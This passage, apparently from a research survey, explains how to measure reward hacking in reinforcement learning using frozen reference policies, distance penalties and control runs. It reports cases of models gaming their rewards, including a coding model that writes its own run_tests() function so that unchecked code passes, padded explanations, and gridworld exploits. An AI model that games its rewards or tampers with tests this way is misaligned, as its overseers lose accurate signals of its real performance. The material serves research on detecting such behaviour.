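|---|---|---|
| Still rising at the end | Rising | The run ended before any peak, or the proxy's errors are mostly noise |
| Rises, then levels off | Levels off | The policy has stopped moving, often because of a KL penalty |
| Rises, then levels off | Rising | Further proxy gains are spurious, and a fall may follow |
| Flat throughout | Rising | The proxy rewards something unrelated to the task |

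The flat curve can be the worst of these. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed around zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Nearly the whole proxy gain was spurious, but a measure based on the true reward's drop from peak to end would have been close to zero.

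## Using a frozen policy as the reference point, and how it misleads

A frozen policy is a copy of the agent whose weights stay fixed. It is the easiest reference to obtain, because every training run starts from some policy and saving a copy takes only disk space. Gao and colleagues used one when they subtracted the starting policy's average from every score, which is why their reward curves begin at zero. Researchers also use frozen policies for three other purposes, and a copy that suits one purpose can produce misleading results when used for another.

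### Four jobs for one copy

| Job | What researchers do with the frozen policy | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison arm | Run it beside agents that went on learning | Did further training change anything? |
| Zero point | Subtract its average reward from every other policy's | How large is the gain? |
| Anchor of a KL penalty | Charge the agent for moving away from it during training | How far may the policy move? |
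| Trusted policy in a definition | Count a policy as a hacker if it does worse than this one | Has hacking occurred? |

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a reference policy as a zero point. Its reference policies include one that imitates real pandemic restrictions and one that imitates a few examples of human driving. Neither is an earlier version of the agent under study, so a reference policy does not have to be the agent's starting policy.

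Of the four uses of a frozen policy, only the KL anchor changes what the agent learns. An experimenter can change the zero point after training by subtracting a different number, but changing the anchor requires training again. When people train language models on human feedback, they often use one copy of the starting model for all four purposes. If they then report that the trained model "stayed close to the reference and beat it", they are using the same copy to limit how far the model moves and to judge whether it improved, although a copy that works well as a limit can be a poor baseline for judging improvement.

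### What a frozen policy controls for

If an experimenter gives the frozen and trained policies the same task and prompts and scores both in the same way, any difference in average reward beyond sampling error comes from the change in weights, not from easier prompts or a more lenient judge. But the difference doesn't show whether the trained policy has become better at the task or at exploiting the proxy.

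Fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour. In the text-based gridworlds of Çağatan and Zhao, GPT-5-mini's hidden score in the boat race was 12.7 at the medium reasoning setting and 21.2 at the high setting. Changing this setting between two evaluations would have moved the reference by 8.5 points, even though the weights were the same. The reasoning setting, sampling temperature, prompt templates and the length allowed for an answer all need to stay fixed.

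### Four agents on seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues used a frozen policy as a comparison arm when they tested a method for keeping hacks out of an agent's training data. They ran four agents on each of seven tasks, with ten random seeds:

- a base agent that trained on the proxy reward
- a gated agent that used the same learning algorithm but could refuse to learn from some experiences
- an oracle agent that trained on the true reward
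- a frozen agent that stopped learning after pretraining

All four began with the same pretrained weights and the same stored experiences. The gate acts when a reward differs from what the agent's own reward model predicts. It then works as follows:

1. It makes two copies of the agent.
2. It trains one copy with the new experience in every batch and the other without it, for the same number of steps (between 500 and 10,000, depending on the task).
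3. It runs both copies and scores them with the agent's current reward model and value estimates.
4. It admits the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

If the scores are always within ε of the true return, the gate never admits an experience that lowers the forecast policy's true return by more than 2ε. The limit is 2ε because one copy's score can be too high by ε while the other's is too low by ε. Errors that affect both copies equally cancel, so any loss is usually smaller than this.

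The gate needs some hack-free experience to start with, and the frozen agent learned only from this experience. In the gridworlds, an agent that explores at random soon finds the exploits, so Opryshko and colleagues built safe versions without them. In the three simulated robot tasks, random movement hardly ever triggers the exploit, so they collected the experience by moving the robots at random in the full task.

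| Task | What the frozen agent learned from | Exploit in the full task |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A version without the bonus | A cell pays a bonus of 5 but draws the agent away from pushing the box up |
| Absent Supervisor | A version in which the supervisor is always present | A shortcut goes unpunished when the supervisor is absent, which is half the time |
| Tomato Watering | A version without the bucket | A bucket makes every tomato look watered |
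| Rocks and Diamonds | A version without the switch | A switch makes rocks pay 10 each instead of costing 1 |
| Reacher, a robot arm | Random movement | Holding the arm's tip in one small region for 15 steps pays 50 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Random movement | Hitting the ground hard at speed sets off a faulty sensor that adds reward |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | Random movement | Running fast with the front close to the ground does the same |

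The base agents hacked the reward, while the gated agents reached a true reward comparable to the oracle's on all seven tasks, although their average in HalfCheetah was slightly lower. To check that the gate was not just blocking every surprising reward, the researchers moved the bonus in Box Moving to where collecting it did not interfere with the box. The gate then admitted everything, and the agent matched the oracle.

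The frozen agent did much worse than the gated one on the robot tasks, but this is weak evidence for the gate. In Ant and HalfCheetah, the frozen agent had learned only from 100,000 steps of random movement, while the others trained for a million steps. Almost any agent that learns to run will beat it, and even one that also exploits the faulty sensor could. Opryshko and colleagues conclude only that learning after pretraining matters on these tasks, which is all the comparison can support. The stronger evidence for the gate is that the gated agent did about as well as the oracle, while the base agent, with the same starting weights and proxy reward, did not.

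In the gridworlds, the frozen agent had at least practised the intended task, but in a version without the exploit. If it avoids the exploit in the full task, that may only show that it never learned to use it.

### Freezing the reward model is different

Opryshko and colleagues also ran an agent with a frozen reward model, which is easy to confuse with the frozen agent. Only the reward model stopped learning after pretraining. The policy kept learning from every experience, without a gate, and used the frozen model's predictions as its reward. The reward model had to stay frozen because, without a gate, it would have learned to predict the exploit's bonus, and the agent would have behaved like the base agent.

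This simple arrangement matched the oracle on five of the seven tasks, where the reward model had learned enough from the hack-free data and the gate added little. In Absent Supervisor, the true reward collapsed, and nine of the ten seeds ended below the oracle's worst seed. In Tomato Watering, the proxy reward rose well above the highest true reward the agent could have earned, while the true reward fell. The Tomato Watering comparison is not a fair test of the gate, because the gated agent also had access to a simulation of the tomatoes' real state.

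An agent with a frozen reward model is still optimising, so it can find errors in that model. In one Ant seed, the reward model's predicted return rose far above anything achievable while the true return collapsed. A frozen policy can't find such errors because it is not optimising.

The case also shows that experimenters should compare the true reward with whichever number the agent was maximising. This agent trained on the frozen model's predictions, not on the environment's reward. In Absent Supervisor, both the environment's reward and the true reward stayed low, so comparing those two would have missed much of the problem.

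### A policy that cannot learn sets a low bar

A frozen policy's rewards don't change, apart from sampling noise, so it has no proxy gain and its baseline-adjusted gap is zero by construction. On a chart that shows only the gap, it looks like the safest agent in the study. Charting the true reward as well would show that the policy doesn't improve and may be among the lowest performers.

The frozen policy's low scores also make the policies that did train look better than they are. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models that Çağatan and Zhao studied, averaged −24 on the observed reward and −23 on the hidden score in the boat race. Training raised the observed reward to about 22 and the hidden score to about 0. The model had learned to step back and forth over one arrow tile instead of completing laps. This is not hacking under the update-level definition, because the model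 improved on both rewards compared with its frozen starting point. The hidden score rose about half as much as the observed reward. The exploit is visible only when the model is compared with a policy that completes laps, which earns about 50 on the hidden score.

A second reference point at the top of the scale helps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rescale the true reward so that the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1:

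scaled score = (J_true(π) − J_true(reference)) ÷ (J_true(oracle) − J_true(reference))

On this scale, with 50 as the top, the boat racer scores about 0.3. It improved on its starting point but missed most of the available improvement.

Opryshko and colleagues ran into a subtler version of this problem while they were developing their gate. At first they trained one copy with the new experience and compared it with the current agent. The copy sometimes won simply because it had trained for longer, so the gate admitted experiences that led to hacking. Suppose, for example, that the current agent earns 10, further training adds 3 and a bad experience costs 2:

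| Agent | True return |
|---|---|
| Current agent | 10 |
| Copy with further training and the bad experience | 11 |
| Copy with further training only | 13 |

The bad experience appears to have a value of 1 when measured against the current agent, but its value is -2 when measured against an equally trained copy. The researchers fixed this by training both copies for the same number of steps. A frozen reference has the same weakness over a whole run, because ordinary learning can improve the policy by more than a hack harms it.

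### The reference may already exploit the reward

The adjusted gap removes any harmless offset in the reference policy's scores, but it also hides any exploit the reference already uses. This is a practical concern with language models because they have already been trained extensively elsewhere.

Çağatan and Zhao tested four large models on the gridworlds without training them on the tasks. The table gives the average observed reward minus the average hidden score on two of the puzzles.

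| Model | Gap in Absent Supervisor | Gap in Tomato Watering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.4 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.7 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 13.5 | 4.0 |

In Absent Supervisor, every model took the short route through the hazard whether or not the supervisor was there. The prompts did not mention the reward, so the models were not knowingly maximising it. It is debatable whether this behaviour counts as hacking, but the behaviour affects the choice of reference.

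The four smaller Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, all scored close to the minimum on both measures before training. In Absent Supervisor, two had no gap between the measures and the other two had a gap of 5 or 6. Çağatan and Zhao therefore attribute the later gap to training rather than to the original models. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden score, though its run stopped before fully converging.

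That final gap of 15 is almost the same as GPT-5-mini's gap without any training. A team that started with the small model would report an adjusted gap of 15, while a team that trained GPT-5-mini and ended with the same final gap would report an adjusted gap of 0.3. The two teams would reach opposite conclusions about equally flawed policies.

A large plain gap at the start of training combined with a small adjusted gap suggests that the reference policy may already use the exploit. Before using a policy as the reference, researchers can guard against this by publishing both its proxy and true rewards and reading a sample of its outputs. If the policy already uses the exploit, the adjusted gap still measures what training added, but measuring how much exploitation remains requires the plain gap or a comparison with a policy that doesn't use the exploit.

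A reward model can inherit the same fault. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that if the pretraining data already reward an agent for collecting boosts instead of finishing a race, their reward model will learn to do the same, and the gate will let the exploit through.

### Training in one setting and scoring in another

The researchers trained the frozen agents in the safe versions of the four gridworlds but scored them in the full ones. Removing an exploit often changes other parts of the environment too. In Absent Supervisor, for instance, the safe version always shows a supervisor, so an agent trained there has never seen the grid without one. Opryshko and colleagues note that what agents learn from the hack-free data transfers only imperfectly.

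They found that even cosmetic changes can matter. When they increased the number of supervisors on the screen from 1 to 10, which had no effect on the rules, the gate caught hacks less consistently because the reward model's predictions were far off on the unfamiliar grids. In another test, they removed two walls from the full version, which opened a safe, shorter route. The gated agent could find this route, but its gate again became less reliable. A frozen agent can't adjust to a new route, so its score would also reflect how much the map had changed.

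Suppose a frozen policy earns 30 in the familiar, safe version of an environment and 20 in the full version, where a trained policy earns 26. The trained policy beats the frozen one by 6 points there, but is 4 points below the frozen policy's score in the safe version. Some or all of the 6-point gain may be recovery of performance lost in the move to the full version. Scoring the frozen policy in both versions before interpreting the gain reveals such a drop. For this comparison to work, the true reward must mean the same thing in both versions, because a longer route or an extra penalty would also lower the score.

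### A retrained reward model moves the reference

Teams often retrain the reward model between rounds, as Wolf and colleagues did in their experiments on repeated training. A frozen policy keeps producing the same distribution of outputs, but the new reward model scores them differently. Using the frozen policy's old average score as the zero point then mixes the scales of the old and new reward models.

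Suppose the average proxy reward of the policy in training rises from 1.5 to 2.1 over a round in which the reward model also changed. Rescoring the frozen policy's outputs with the new reward model raises their average from 1.0 to 1.4. If the new reward model adds the same constant to every score, 0.4 of the trained policy's 0.6 rise comes from the change in the reward model and 0.2 from the change in the policy.

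The subtraction fails if the new model stretches the scale instead. Multiplying every old score by 1.4 takes the frozen policy from 1.0 to 1.4 and would take an unchanged policy from 1.5 to 2.1. In that case the policy contributed nothing, and the 0.2 is an artefact. To tell these apart, the experimenter can save the earlier policy's outputs and rescore them with the new model:

| New model's score for the earlier policy | Rise due to the reward model | Rise due to the policy |
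|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Scoring both policies with the same reward model avoids the problem. Opryshko and colleagues do this in their gate, where the reward model keeps learning between checks but stays fixed while it scores the two copies.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues update the proxy in a way that should also limit changes to the reference policy's score. They start with a hand-written reward and learn a correction to it from preferences between the trained policy's behaviour and the reference policy's. When the original reward ranks a pair wrongly, their method discourages changes to the preferred behaviour's score, so it mostly lowers the other score. When the trained policy is hacking, the reference policy's behaviour is often the preferred one, so its score should stay fairly stable. But the method weakens this restraint over successive rounds, so the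 reference policy is still worth rescoring.

### Refreshing the reference resets the distance

As training continues, a penalty for distance from the original policy can become so large that the policy stops improving. One response is to replace the original reference with a recent copy of the policy. This lets the policy change further, but distance from the reference then measures only how far the policy has moved since the last replacement.

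Suppose a policy uses an exploit in 1% of its outputs at the start, and in 10%, 50% and 90% after the first, second and third rounds. For simplicity, assume its outputs differ only in whether they use the exploit.

| Exploit rate over the round | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% → 10% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10% → 50% | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| 50% → 90% | 0.37 | 3.82 |

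In the last round, the divergence from the latest reference fell, while the divergence from the original reference more than doubled. The three rounds' divergences sum to only 1.02 nats, which is less than the divergence from the original, because KL divergences from successive references do not add up to the divergence from the first.

Other measurements also reset. If each round lowers the true reward by 1% and the evaluation can detect only changes above 3%, no single round looks harmful, but ten rounds lower it by almost 10%. The 2ε limit on the damage from one admitted experience has the same weakness, because it does not limit the total damage from many.

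Opryshko and colleagues tested a reference that was as recent as possible. One variant of their gate compared the policy just before each training step with the policy just after it, and this did not reliably prevent hacking. A single step barely changes behaviour, and by the time behaviour does change, the value estimates and reward model that score it already favour the exploit. The gate worked much better when the two policies had many steps to diverge.

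Updating the reference policy during training is still reasonable. Evaluators can correct the measurements by keeping the original reference and reporting divergence and both rewards (proxy and true) relative to it, alongside any figures for the latest reference.

### A definition built on a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues give the reference policy a larger role by making it part of the definition of reward hacking. Their definition has two conditions:

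1. Over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, the proxy reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward.
2. A policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

The first condition rules out absurd proxies such as the exact negative of the true reward, which has a correlation of −1. The second condition sets a definite threshold, which they say earlier work lacked. They reason that if a designer's optimised policy earns less true reward than the reference policy, the designer would have done better to use the reference.

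They consider unhackability too restrictive, along with definitions that limit how far the two rewards may differ in any state. They defend their own definition as less restrictive because it requires correlation only in the states that the reference policy tends to visit. The proxy may be wrong by any amount in states that the policy rarely or never visits, which is where they expect the worst errors. A learned reward model meets the condition if it is accurate on the reference policy's behaviour. They prove that the correlation is at least 0.9 if the model's mean squared error on that behaviour is at most a tenth of the variance of the true reward.

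The definition also leads to a guarantee. Rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus a remainder, and the remainder has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². When the policy changes, the average of any quantity can shift by at most its standard deviation times √χ², where χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the reference:

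χ² = average of (frequency under π ÷ frequency under the reference − 1), over the states and actions that π visits

The proxy gain is r times the true gain plus the shift in the remainder, so

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 0.9 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. If the policy moved further for the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 4, the bound is (0.9 − 1.2) ÷ 0.8 = −0.375, and the true reward may have fallen.

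This bound suggests training on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Language-model training usually penalizes KL divergence instead, which grows much more slowly as the policy favors outputs that the reference almost never produces. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference gave 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats and χ² is 99. If the reference gave that answer 0.01% of the time, the KL divergence only doubles, but χ² rises to 9,999.

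In a language-model experiment that used a larger reward model as the true reward, the reference policy scored 16.4. Training without a penalty gave a score of 9.2, compared with 16.8 for the best KL penalty and 16.9 for the best χ² penalty. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between seeds, although the χ² results varied less.

The guarantee doesn't cover a policy that does something the reference policy never does. The experimenter also needs a value for r, which requires some measurements of the true reward. And the bound can stay at or below zero even when a better policy exists. Laidlaw and colleagues construct such cases for every correlation between 0 and 1.

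### Distance from the reference is not hacking

The bound explains why large distances are risky, but a policy can also move far from its reference without reward hacking, by learning a much better way to do the task. A policy can also hack the reward while staying close to its reference. In a simulation of diabetes treatment that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the small reductions add up and the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range.

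For this reason they recommend comparing how often each policy reaches each state (its occupancy), not just the actions it takes there. In the diabetes task, penalizing differences in actions failed to improve on the reference policy, while penalizing differences in occupancy brought the true reward close to what a policy trained on the true reward achieves. For a language model that gives a single response to each prompt, the two measures of difference are the same.

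In their study of sudden drops in true reward, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt set up a task in which a detector compares an unknown policy with a trusted one and classifies whether the unknown policy's behaviour is aberrant. Their baseline detectors measure the distance between the two policies' action probabilities. Such a detector can find a policy that behaves unusually, but it can't distinguish an exploit from an unfamiliar improvement.

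Opryshko and colleagues tested whether a penalty on distance could separate the two. For each gridworld and seed, they took the frozen policy (F), a policy that hacks (H) and the oracle (O). They gave each a score equal to its proxy return J minus λ times its distance D from the frozen policy, then asked whether any positive penalty weight λ would put the oracle first. It has to meet two conditions:

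to beat the frozen policy: λ × D_O < J_O − J_F

to beat the hacking policy: λ × (D_H − D_O) > J_H − J_O

Suppose the frozen policy earns 10, the oracle earns 14 at a distance of 2, and the hacking policy earns 30 at a distance of 5. With a penalty of λ times distance, the oracle scores above the frozen policy only if λ is below 2, and above the hacking policy only if λ is above 5.3, so no λ ranks the oracle first. If the hacking policy earned only 17, any λ between 1 and 2 would. The penalty can therefore separate the policies only when the exploit's reward is modest and the hacking policy is far from the frozen one.

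The table shows the percentage of the ten seeds for which some weight worked. The learning algorithm produces values for actions, not probabilities, so the researchers converted these values into policies in two ways. The soft policy chooses each action with probability proportional to an exponential of its value. The other takes the highest-valued action but acts at random 5% of the time.

| Policy | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
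|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly best action | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly best action | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty weight worked. Elsewhere, the result depended heavily on how the researchers converted values into probabilities, so the individual percentages are not precise estimates of how well penalties work. Even the successes overstate how well the penalty works, because each seed could use a different weight and finding a suitable one required knowing which policy was the oracle.

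These results are compatible with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose occupancy penalties improved on the reference in every environment where they tried them, including a version of the tomato game. The test above considers only three fixed policies and requires the oracle to rank first. Training with a penalty can settle on a fourth policy, between the frozen one and the oracle, that improves on the reference without hacking. The penalty may therefore be useful even when no weight would select the best policy.

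A reference policy can also be useful when no one measures distance from it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collect preferences between its behaviour and the trained policy's, and use them to find where the proxy is wrong. Their method matched or outperformed the alternatives they tested even when the reference was a randomly initialised policy, which would be useless as an anchor. The preferences came from simulated judges who used the true reward, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with human judges.

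### Above the reference but far below honest training

Under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy that beats the reference policy is not reward hacking, even if it falls far short of what training on the true reward would achieve. They chose this deliberately, arguing that mediocre results from optimising a proxy are not necessarily reward hacking and that a definition needs a threshold somewhere. But the reference policy then determines how much damage an exploit can do before it counts as reward hacking.

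The table gives the median true reward over five seeds in their experiments, with the most successful penalty in each environment. The last column is the share of the available improvement, on the scale that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use. Traffic and diabetes rewards are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | True reward | Share of available gain |
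|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 | 21% |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Tomato game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 | 124% |

All four policies count as hacking without a penalty, because they earned less true reward than the reference policy, but none do with the best penalty. The diabetes and pandemic policies therefore get the same classification when penalised, although the diabetes policy achieved most of the available improvement and the pandemic policy about a fifth. The penalised figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best penalty by its true reward. In the tomato game, the penalised policy did better than the oracle policy, which was trained on the true reward, so an oracle's score is not always an upper limit.

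The low figure for the pandemic policy could be due to the penalty rather than to exploitation of the proxy, because holding a policy near the reference would also prevent some genuine improvement. To find out, an experimenter could train a policy on the true reward with the same penalty. The penalty would be the likely cause if that policy also achieved only a fifth of the available gain, and the flawed proxy would be the likely cause if it achieved much more.

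A weak reference makes the threshold almost meaningless. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, with noiseless preferences and several other idealised assumptions, their corrected reward is unhackable under this definition once the trained policy stops changing. They do this by showing that the policy is at least as good as the reference. If the reference acts at random, the proof guarantees only that the trained policy does no worse than that. They use a stricter standard for calling a proxy misspecified, comparing the proxy's optimal policy with the best policy under the true reward.

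## Control runs that separate hacking from ordinary learning

Researchers use control runs, which repeat the training with one thing changed, to estimate what the training would have produced without the flaw in the reward. A frozen policy can't provide this estimate because it only shows how the agent behaved at the start.

### One run measured against three references

Suppose a coding model solves 30% of its problems before training. It then trains on a test suite with a loophole and ends with a true score of 0.35 and a proxy score of 0.90. A second run starts from the same weights but uses a test suite without the loophole, and it ends at 0.50 on both scores. A third run, in which a coin toss decides every reward, ends at 0.40 on both. All these numbers are invented.

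| Reference | Its score on both rewards | Hacking run's extra proxy reward | Hacking run's extra true reward | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 0.30 | +0.60 | +0.05 | 92% |
| Random-reward run | 0.40 | +0.50 | −0.05 | 110% |
| Loophole-free run | 0.50 | +0.40 | −0.15 | 138% |

The spurious share (the fraction of the proxy difference with no matching true difference) rises from 92% to 138%, although the hacking run is the same in every row. The baseline-adjusted gap is 0.55 in every row because none of the references has a gap. The share rises because the adjusted gap is divided by a smaller proxy difference.

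The choice of baseline also changes whether the update counts as hacking. The model improved on both rewards relative to the frozen policy, so the update-level definition doesn't count this as hacking. It does count when the baseline is the loophole-free run, because the model has more proxy reward and less true reward than that run. The two comparisons are consistent, since ordinary learning raised true reward by 0.20 and the loophole reduced that gain by 0.15, leaving 0.05. The net gain of 0.05 matters for deciding whether to replace the old model, and the loss of 0.15 matters for deciding whether to repair the tests.

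The loss of 0.15 may have occurred because the exploit earned so much reward that the model never learned to solve more problems, or because the model did learn and then stopped using what it had learned. Testing checkpoints from throughout training can show which happened. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, the share of programs passing the better tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 before falling to 0.12, so that model had improved before it got worse.

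### What each control changes

| Control | What changes | What the comparison isolates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle run | The true reward replaces the proxy | The effect of all the proxy's errors together | The true reward for every training output |
| Loophole-free run | One known flaw is gone | The effect of that flaw | Another run and a fix that works |
| Random-reward run | A coin toss replaces the proxy | Gains that need no information from the reward | Another run, with several seeds |
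| Format-only run | Only the layout of an answer earns reward | Gains from presenting answers as the scorer expects | Another run |
| Compute-matched runs | Both sides get equal training or equal answer length | Gains that don't come from a larger budget | Little, if planned in advance |
| KL-matched checkpoints | Both policies are equally far from the start | How much true reward the same movement bought | More saved checkpoints and more scoring |

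An oracle run and a loophole-free run measure different things unless the loophole is the proxy's only error. If the loophole-free run scores 0.50 and the oracle 0.60, the proxy's remaining errors lower the score by another 0.10. Because Opryshko and colleagues included an oracle arm as well as a frozen one, their study could show more than just that training helps.

### An oracle run with an exact true reward

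*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which an oracle run is feasible. A model with 4 billion parameters explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a separate program can compute exactly which features settled each decision. The true reward is high when an explanation cites those features and leaves out the others.

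The researchers trained the model on this reward and on deliberately weakened versions of it. It scored 0.731 before training.

| What the training reward checks | Final true reward | Change from the start | Shortfall from the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (oracle run) | 0.871 | +0.140 | 0 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 | −0.064 | 0.204 |
| Whether the deciding features are present, ignoring extras | 0.692 | −0.039 | 0.179 |
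| Whether the decision is right | 0.714 | −0.017 | 0.157 |

The second row shows reward hacking by padding. A model that cites nearly every feature is bound to include enough of them to settle the decision. One late explanation cited eight features when three were enough, and the proxy reward ended at 0.940.

The last row shows no clear harm relative to the starting policy, since the fall of 0.017 is smaller than its standard error. The result is far below the oracle run's, but hacking did not cause that shortfall. The model already got nearly every decision right, so its responses to a prompt usually earned the same reward. The algorithm learns from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, and in 137 of 150 steps there were none. A shortfall from an oracle run can therefore come from a proxy that provides too little training signal as well as from hacking, and someone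 has to read the outputs to tell which occurred.

Oracle runs also vary. The two runs that averaged 0.871 ended at 0.838 and 0.905, a difference as large as the entire fall under the padded-explanation reward. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated that comparison with other models and software, they found a shortfall in all 10 runs, and it exceeded two standard errors in seven, but its size did not replicate.

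### Removing a loophole from a coding task

A coding experiment with Qwen3-4B shows why a loophole-free control run is useful. The model trained on medium and hard LeetCode problems. Each prompt included the name of the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but not its code. If the model wrote its own run_tests(), the environment ran that version instead of the real tests, so the model could get full marks with a function that checked nothing.

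*SimHack* (2026), a later study of the same loophole, gives its reward formula as 0.5 for code that compiles plus 3 for code that passes either the real tests or the model's own tests. A correct solution therefore earns no more than a successful hack.

In the first experiment, the model discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps. The three arms then gave these results on test problems:

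| Arm | Hacked answers | What the arm adds |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | About 0% | Shows that the behaviour was not already common |
| Trained without the loophole | About 0% | Shows that training on code does not produce it by itself |
| Trained with the loophole | About 79% | Shows what happens when the exploit pays |

In another 14% of cases, the model trained with the loophole solved the problem but also wrote its own run_tests(). These answers get full scores from both rewards, so they can be detected only by inspecting the code. With these cases included, the model tried to replace the tests about 93% of the time.

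Comparing the hacking model with the untrained model alone would not have revealed the loss of correctness, because the hacking model was the more accurate of the two. Its accuracy was between 14% and 21% (the 14% plus at most the remaining 7%), while the untrained model solved about 12% of the test problems.

The control removed both the loophole and the prompt's mention of run_tests(), so it does not fully isolate the effect of the loophole. The mention alone led to little hacking in the untrained model, which hacked or tried to hack only 0.09% of the time when the prompt included it. In a single run, the hacking rate under training fell to about 21% when the prompt explained how the function should behave, so some of the original hacks may have come from misunderstanding the request.

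Other versions of the task showed the model the test function and asked it to return the function with its solution. The untrained model and the loophole-free run both sometimes tampered with the function, so the tampering rate in the hacking arm overstates the effect of the loophole unless the experimenter subtracts the rate in the control.

Training with a loophole can also produce a more accurate model than training without one, so a loophole-free run does not set an upper limit on accuracy. This happened when the experimenters penalised every hack using a perfect detector, though they did not establish why.

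### Checking that the control is clean

Blocking one exploit may leave others. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports that models whose usual exploits stopped working moved to whichever weaknesses still earned reward. An experimenter should therefore score the control run, too, on both the proxy and true rewards. If the gap between them grows during training, the model has found another flaw and the run is no longer a loophole-free reference.

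The control should also start from weights that have never trained on the flawed reward. In the same experiments, switching a model to the gold reward suppressed visible hacking, but hacking returned quickly once the model went back to the flawed reward. A run that switches to the gold reward halfway through measures recovery from hacking rather than ordinary learning.

The reward may be flawed even if the hacking arm and its control finish with equal results. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained policies on the scores of a language-model judge and counted only the rise in exploitable patterns from step 0, so the judge's initial mistakes did not count as hacking. It seeded the policies in the main runs with such patterns. An unseeded policy, trained against a judge chosen as a positive control, produced the patterns only 5 times in 76,800 samples and never began to exploit them.

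### Rewarding only the format

A format-only run tests whether a model improved by learning the layout the scorer requires. One small experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 school mathematics problems, with a prompt that asked for the final answer inside special tags. A response counts as correct in the accuracy column if its last number is the right answer.

| Training reward | Format compliance | Accuracy |
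|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Right answer anywhere in the response | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 70% right answer, 30% tags | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

When tags were the only thing rewarded, accuracy had already dropped to 0.060 by step 20. Once nearly every response had its tags, all the responses to a prompt earned the same reward, so nothing pushed accuracy back up. Better formatting therefore cannot explain the accuracy gains in the other two rows in this setting, since learning the format alone lowered accuracy. Each row is a single run, so the effect sizes are rough.

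Formatting matters more when the reward requires both tags and a right answer. In one run of this kind, the score under this reward rose from 0.100 to 0.270, and formatting accounts for two-thirds of the gain. Compliance with the tag format rose from 0.417 to 0.890. At the start, 24% of tagged answers were right, and at that rate the extra tags alone would have raised the score to about 0.21. Accuracy judged by the last number in each response rose only from 0.265 to 0.282.

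### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

A reward assigned by coin toss contains no information about which answers are right, so training on it should have no effect on average. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an exception when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

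| What earned the reward | Gain over the untrained model (points) | Gain over the random-reward run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 7.7 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 | 5.7 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 | 2.7 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 0 |
| Putting something in the answer box | 13.8 | −7.6 |

The last column shows why this control is needed. A team that trained on the format reward and compared the result only with the untrained model would report a gain of 13.8 points. Training on the coin-toss reward produced a larger gain, so the 13.8 points are not evidence that the content of the format reward helped. The last column does not exactly divide the gain into two causes, though, because informative rewards can change a model differently than random ones do.

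The effect depended on the model. Spurious rewards mostly left Llama and OLMo models' scores flat or lowered them. On AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data cutoff, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

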